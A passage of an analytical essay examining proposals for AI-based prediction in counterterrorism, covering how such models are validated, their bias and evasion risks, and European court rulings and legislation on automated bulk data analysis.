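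The authors also did not test whether the system can foresee violence. They applied their tracker to Osama bin Laden's statements and showed that his language became more violent for a time after 2001, which was already known. They estimated that only about a quarter of the terrorists' statements in their data had terrorist content. The copyright notice is dated 2020–2021, and a current language model would capture the meaning of the quotations better than their encoder did, but it would be just as hard to validate.

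*Unifying the Extremes* (Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real forecast because it used what people had written before they joined extremist forums. It compared 82 Reddit users who later became active in forums for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it, with 100 ordinary Reddit users. Software measured how closely each post resembled 89 statements from psychological questionnaires on extremism and related traits, and reduced the results to 11 scores. A model then used those scores to predict who would join the forums. The researchers cross-validated it, training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

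They measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen future member above a randomly chosen other user. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored just over 0.6 up to ten months before people joined, and about 0.9 three to four months before. This is good evidence that people's language changes before they join such a forum. However, the model predicts who will join a forum, not who will commit violence, and most of what it predicts is legal.

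The comparison may also have been too easy. The 82 were committed members, active in at least ten of twelve months. The incel posts date from 2016 to 2020 and average 109 words, while the ordinary users' posts date from 2014 to 2016 and average 47. Such differences could partly explain the software's apparent success. The software can also give a post a high score because of similar wording, even when the meaning is different. Lahnala and colleagues give the example of a woman who promised to be especially kind to unattractive people and received a high score for being "cold and calculating". In the study, 82 of the 182 people were future members. The share among all Reddit users would be tiny, so even software with a high AUC could wrongly flag many people.

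### Bias and evasion

McKendrick cites ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of bias between groups. The study found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk twice as often as black defendants. In counterterrorism, a feature such as travel to certain countries can stand in for ethnicity or religion even if the developers leave both out.

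Acting on a model's predictions can also create evidence for them. If the police send more officers to an area because a model marks it as dangerous, they will record more crime there, and when those records are fed back into the model, they will seem to confirm its prediction. The same could happen to a community that an agency already watches more closely than others.

Testing each group separately reveals the problem but not how to fix it. If one group of a million people contains 100 terrorists and another of the same size contains 10, a model with 50 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent will wrongly flag about 1,000 people in each. About 5 per cent of the flags in the first group will be right, but only 0.5 per cent in the second. To make flags equally likely to be right in both groups, the agency would have to set different thresholds, and an innocent person's risk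 of being flagged would then depend on their group. McKendrick acknowledges that there is no agreed way to ensure that a model is fair. Somebody has to choose which kind of error to equalise, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

Terrorists also have a reason to defeat the model, unlike most of the people whose behaviour companies predict. McKendrick's examples come from image recognition, where researchers got a model to classify a panda as a gibbon by making small changes to the picture. She calls this vulnerability an unsolved problem. People who suspect that an agency is looking for a pattern in their behaviour may be able to avoid detection just by changing their habits. If half of the 500 couriers whom SKYNET might have caught had done so, correct flags would have fallen to 250, while the 4,400 wrong ones would have remained because innocent people have no reason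 to change their habits. A test on old records would not reveal this drop, since the people in those records did not know about the model.

### What a convincing test would report

The developers would have to fix the model and its threshold first, then run it on new data about an ordinary population that included nobody from the training set. They would report how many people the model scored and flagged, how many flags were right, and how many terrorists it missed, with a margin of error for each figure. They would break these figures down by group and by period, partly to show whether accuracy fell as tactics changed. They would also compare the model with a simple rule and with the agency's existing methods. Finally, they would report how many hours the reviews took and what happened to the people wrongly flagged.

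Such a test would be slow, because a country might wait many years for a hundred comparable cases. It would also be awkward to run, because an agency can hardly ignore a flag just to find out whether an attack follows. If it acts on the flag, though, it may never learn what the person would have done. Testers could partly solve this by checking the flags against plotters whom investigators found by other means. They would also have to follow up the people whom the model flagged and nobody had suspected. For SKYNET, those are the users of the 479 phones in the top 500 that were not already NSA targets.

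## Does automated analysis of a whole population respect human rights?

Even an accurate model would have to scan the data of millions of innocent people to find a few terrorists. McKendrick thinks this may be acceptable, because scanning most people's data with software and deleting it immediately may intrude less than storing it for someone to read later. Her critics reply that the state intrudes as soon as it collects and profiles everyone's data, even if no official ever reads it.

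### Software and human readers

McKendrick points out that many companies tacitly accept that scrutiny by a machine is less intrusive than scrutiny by a person. Her example is Google, whose software processed the contents of Gmail messages. She sees the same assumption behind bulk interception, where agencies' systems automatically discard much of what they collect. But she doesn't regard the question as settled. The answer depends on the type of data and the analysis, and the public would need some assurance that agencies follow the rules.

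McKendrick's argument also depends on what she compares automated analysis with. If an agency scans a woman's phone records and deletes them within a second, it intrudes less than if it had kept them for a year, but more than if it had never had them. McKendrick suggests comparing automated analysis with blanket retention because that was "the default approach" at the time. But the EU Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that states could not require blanket retention of communications data to fight crime, so her baseline was partly a practice that EU law already forbade.

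Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) described both sides of the dispute in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a study GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. One view is that AI could reduce intrusion because people would review less personal data. The other is that the intrusion is the same whether an algorithm or a person processes the data.

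Each view applies to a different harm. Someone whose messages are read only by software is spared the embarrassment of a stranger knowing their secrets, but software can cast wrongful suspicion on them as easily as an analyst can. Software can also read messages that no agency would ever have had the staff to read, so the intrusion may be smaller for each person but larger for the population.

### The critics' case

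*States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, describes prediction as part of a longer change in the law. Since 2001, states have criminalised earlier stages of preparation and added administrative measures, such as residence orders and loss of citizenship, that need no conviction. In 2006 the Netherlands lowered the threshold for using special investigative powers in terrorism cases from reasonable suspicion to "indications". AI predictions now help officials decide who should face such measures.

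An official who restricts someone's movements has to show that the restriction is necessary to counter a threat. The paper's main objection is that using a model to identify threats shifts part of that judgment from the official to the model. States have no agreed definition of a terrorist threat, so the model may classify more and more people as threats without anyone noticing. People also cannot effectively challenge a restriction if the authorities cannot explain the score that led to it.

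ICCT understates the role people play. It says they only collect training data and choose a learning method, but they also set the threshold and, under McKendrick's conditions, decide on any serious intervention. Its German example, the risk assessment tool RADAR-iTE, is a structured questionnaire that officers complete about people they already know of, so it is closer to suspect-led investigation. The objection about reasons is much stronger, since an officer who approves a restriction mainly because of a high score still has to explain the score.

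Privacy International goes further in its 2025 submission to Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights. It argues that states cannot adequately reduce some of the risks, and that they should neither design nor deploy AI for counterterrorism until they have shown that they can comply with human rights law. Because this rule covers design, it would stop many of the experiments on historical data that McKendrick would allow. Privacy International sees some of the greatest risks in biometrics, social media monitoring, and profiling for military decisions. At a UN event on Saul's work, it added that risk models can turn ordinary people into suspects without solid grounds.

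Saul published his own position paper in 2025. He argues that new counterterrorism technologies have already led to abuses against journalists, human rights defenders and political opponents, and he sees "good reason to expect the same from AI". Staff of Privacy International and the monitoring group Statewatch quote this argument in Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*. Starling Lab (2026) quotes another passage, in which he warns that AI-driven mass surveillance can suppress dissidents and minorities. The concept note for a discussion of his paper, the UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), lists rights well beyond privacy, including liberty, religion, political participation and life. It also warns that companies with a stake in the AI boom may overstate the benefits.

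Saul argues from how states have used earlier tools. This is strong evidence about countries without independent courts, but weaker evidence about a democracy that adopted all of McKendrick's controls. According to Just Security, he thinks regulation like the EU's could work if states avoid "excessive exceptions" for national security, policing and borders.

### The case law in 2019

European courts ask whether a surveillance measure has a clear basis in law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The EU Court of Justice requires strict necessity, which McKendrick summarises as targeted surveillance under precise, objective rules, with effective safeguards against abuse. The European Court of Human Rights, a non-EU court that still has jurisdiction over Britain, gives states more discretion over national security.

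McKendrick cites a German search for terrorist "sleeper cells" as an example of a failed measure. The authorities selected people by fixed characteristics, such as religion, and checked them against other databases. McKendrick emphasises that the characteristics came from impressions of earlier attacks rather than rigorous evidence. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled against the search, objected that the authorities had searched the data of unsuspected people when there was no specific threat, so better statistics would not have met its objection.

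McKendrick found "scant" international case law on how automation affects proportionality. In 2014 the EU Court said that safeguards matter more when software processes personal data. In July 2017 it blocked an agreement to send passenger records to Canada, partly because of the automated analysis. That opinion helps McKendrick's case more than she suggests, because its conditions are very similar to hers. It required models to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and it required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities acted against a passenger.

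She also cited two 2018 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. One accepted bulk interception in principle but found fault with Britain's safeguards, and the other upheld Sweden's system. The court's Grand Chamber later reheard both cases.

### The rulings since 2019

The Grand Chamber's *Big Brother Watch* judgment of May 2021 gives McKendrick her best support. The court treated bulk interception as a process that grows more intrusive at each stage: a system collects the communications, software applies search terms, analysts read what the software selects, and the agency keeps or shares the results. Privacy rights apply from the first stage, but the court held that intercepting communications and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly significant interference. This is close to her claim about software that scans and deletes.

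Britain still lost, because its law had not required independent authorisation at the outset or proper control of the search terms. The court also ruled against Sweden that day, reversing the decision McKendrick had cited. The court's approach supports her emphasis on regulating what happens after collection. However, the British case was about intercepting and searching communications, and the judges did not decide whether a state may score everyone on how closely they resemble a terrorist.

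The EU Court had come closer to that question in October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*. A French law let the authorities require telecommunications companies to run algorithms over their users' connection data to look for signs of a terrorist threat. The authorities could identify a user only after a match. The court still called the interference particularly serious, because the software checked everyone, including people without even a remote link to terrorism. This weakens McKendrick's suggestion that the automated stage may barely intrude.

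The court allowed a state to use such analysis when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The state has to limit the analysis to the period strictly necessary, and a court or independent body has to be able to review the decision and bind the government. The criteria have to be reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person has to re-examine every match. Most of this resembles McKendrick's scheme, except for the time limit. She would let an agency keep its access as long as the data had enough predictive value, while the ruling requires the analysis to stop when the threat passes, however good the model is.

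The two courts differ partly because the European Court of Human Rights was describing messages that a system intercepts and throws away, while the EU Court was describing software that compares every user with a pattern of suspicious behaviour. Population-wide analysis looks much more like the second. Britain, McKendrick's own country, has left the EU, so the EU Court's stricter ruling does not bind its agencies.

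EU law requires the authorities to assess air passengers against criteria set in advance. In *Ligue des droits humains*, its June 2022 judgment on passengers' records, the EU Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention. McKendrick had similarly accepted that a model should not keep adapting after it has been tested.

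The judgment gives McKendrick less support on explanation. The court warned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, a person cannot review the match properly and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy. Freezing a neural network's weights does not make it understandable, so a frozen network could meet McKendrick's tests of accuracy and still leave a court unable to find out why it produced a match. The judgment also barred the authorities from keeping every passenger's data for five years. After six months they may keep only the records of passengers whom objective evidence links to terrorism or serious crime. This limit supports her case for early deletion.

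Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went furthest in distinguishing the use of data from access to it. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link and analyse data they already held. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. The court found that automated analysis itself interferes with privacy, even when the police obtained the data lawfully, because it can produce new knowledge about people. It struck down Hamburg's provision and ordered Hesse to rewrite its provision, because both allowed far-reaching analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger.

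This ruling supports McKendrick's complaint that laws regulate access to data much more than its use. But the judges counted the amount and type of data as part of the intrusion, along with the method of analysis, and did not offer stricter rules on use in return for wider access. Under their approach, legislators can allow a simple comparison of limited data fairly freely but must set a much higher threshold for open-ended profiling.

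### New legislation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the use of AI directly, as McKendrick wanted. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. It permits tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. If the police ran the model that flagged Tom, the nurse in the earlier example, its first stage would probably be unlawful. That stage scored him on his bookings and payments before anyone had such facts about him.

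An intelligence agency could run the same model without breaking the Act, which does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. According to Just Security, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also exempts national security from certain safeguards. Constitutional law and human rights law still apply, but no AI regulator has to check the model. The agencies most likely to attempt what McKendrick describes are therefore exempt from the Act, while the police face its strictest rules. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many police tools, do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

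Britain, by contrast, loosened its rules with the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which created a lighter regime for bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The factors that decide whether a dataset qualifies include the nature of the data, whether people made it public themselves and how widely known it is. A minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must both approve a warrant for an ordinary bulk dataset. Under the lighter regime, a commissioner can approve a whole category, and the head of an agency can then authorise individual datasets within it. The agencies had told David Anderson, whose 2023 review recommended the change, that the old rules hindered them in training machine learning models.

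The Act is the closest any legislature has come to McKendrick's proposal for wider access to less intrusive data, but it omits her main condition. Agencies have to show that holding a dataset is necessary and proportionate, but not that a model built on it predicts anything. The idea of a low expectation of privacy also becomes less convincing when an agency combines sources. McKendrick accepts that analysing information in aggregate can invade privacy even if every item is public. A public petition, a sports club's results and a photograph of a street may each be harmless, but together they may show where someone lives, what they believe and when they are away.

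### Risks that good rules may not contain

People who believe that software is always watching them may avoid lawful searches, meetings or opinions. McKendrick takes this chilling effect seriously and acknowledges that automation could reduce the intrusion on each individual while making everyone feel watched. She cites experiments in which a picture of eyes changed people's behaviour, but also sceptics who note that dissent continued after the 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell suddenly after those disclosures. His study is better evidence than the experiments with eyes, although other changes in the news may explain part of the fall, and reading an encyclopaedia is not the same as taking part in politics.

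McKendrick replies that governments should anticipate such effects when they write the law, perhaps with methods that measure harm to society as well as to individuals. This proposal is too vague to be a safeguard. Early deletion reassures only people who know about it and believe it. In 2014, without waiting for such measurements, the EU Court counted the likely feeling of constant surveillance as one reason blanket data retention was such a serious interference with rights.

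Function creep is easier to document. New York installed its Domain Awareness System to counter terrorism, but the police came to use it for crime in general. The appraisal McKendrick cites found very few counterterrorism uses. In one, after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the police set an alert for the attackers' vehicle, which never reached the city. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, Saul's predecessor, said in UN News (2023) that exceptional justifications for surveillance "often turn into mundane regular use".

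McKendrick's answer is to let only approved models query the data. This protects well against improper use, but a government can still approve a model for a new purpose. France did something similar in 2024, when its parliament extended the algorithms at issue in *La Quadrature du Net*, originally confined to terrorism, to foreign interference on a trial basis. Each extension may be reasonable, but it becomes easier to justify once the system exists and the state has paid for it.

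Governments can also widen a system's purpose by calling more people terrorists, as McKendrick recognises. ICCT gives the extreme case of Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities have used AI to flag Uyghurs as supposed threats and have detained many of them without trial. Just Security describes how a UN programme helped Azerbaijan, which imprisons journalists and political activists, to build its system for monitoring travellers. According to the article, the UN's own software did not directly enable the arrests.

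McKendrick replies that many counterterrorism practices are open to abuse, and that this one would need continuous monitoring. This is her least satisfactory answer, because the model is trained on cases that the state has labelled as terrorism. If ministers classify a protest movement as terrorist, a retrained model will start to flag people who resemble its members. It could still pass every accuracy test, because the tests would use the same labels. An independent body would have to approve the labels as well as the model, and she does not propose one.

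Someone whom a model wrongly flags may never find out, and so may never complain. McKendrick acknowledges that EU data protection law exempts government agencies from its rules on automated decisions. She presents Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services partly in secret, as a compromise that many people consider fair. The court in *Big Brother Watch* viewed the tribunal even more favourably, calling it a robust remedy because people can complain if they merely suspect that an agency has intercepted their messages.

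In January 2023 the tribunal ruled, in a case brought by Privacy International and the campaign group Liberty, that MI5 had held bulk data unlawfully for several years because of serious failures in how it reviewed and deleted the data. The ruling shows that the tribunal can expose a systemic failure, and how much McKendrick's scheme relies on deletion that outsiders cannot see. It is less encouraging for someone like Tom, who would have no reason to suspect that anyone had opened his file. *La Quadrature du Net* partly solves this. If the authorities identify someone after a match to examine their data more closely, they have to tell that person once doing so would no longer endanger their work. McKendrick does not propose a duty to notify people.

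Her final protection is that a human makes the decision, but a tired analyst with a long list may just approve what the software suggests. McKendrick notes that the quality of review depends on training and on how the system presents its results, and she questions whether a token human role would satisfy the law. The EU Court has since partly answered that question in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision. In its passenger records judgment, the court also said that reviewers need objective criteria and that the authorities should prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's where the two differ.

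An agency could test whether the analysts who review a model's output think for themselves. It could mix files of people it knows to be innocent into their lists, hide the scores from some analysts and compare the results. If the analysts who saw a high score kept many more of the innocent people under suspicion, the agency would know that the review was not working. Neither ruling includes a way to check reviewers' independence, and McKendrick does not ask for such a test of them.
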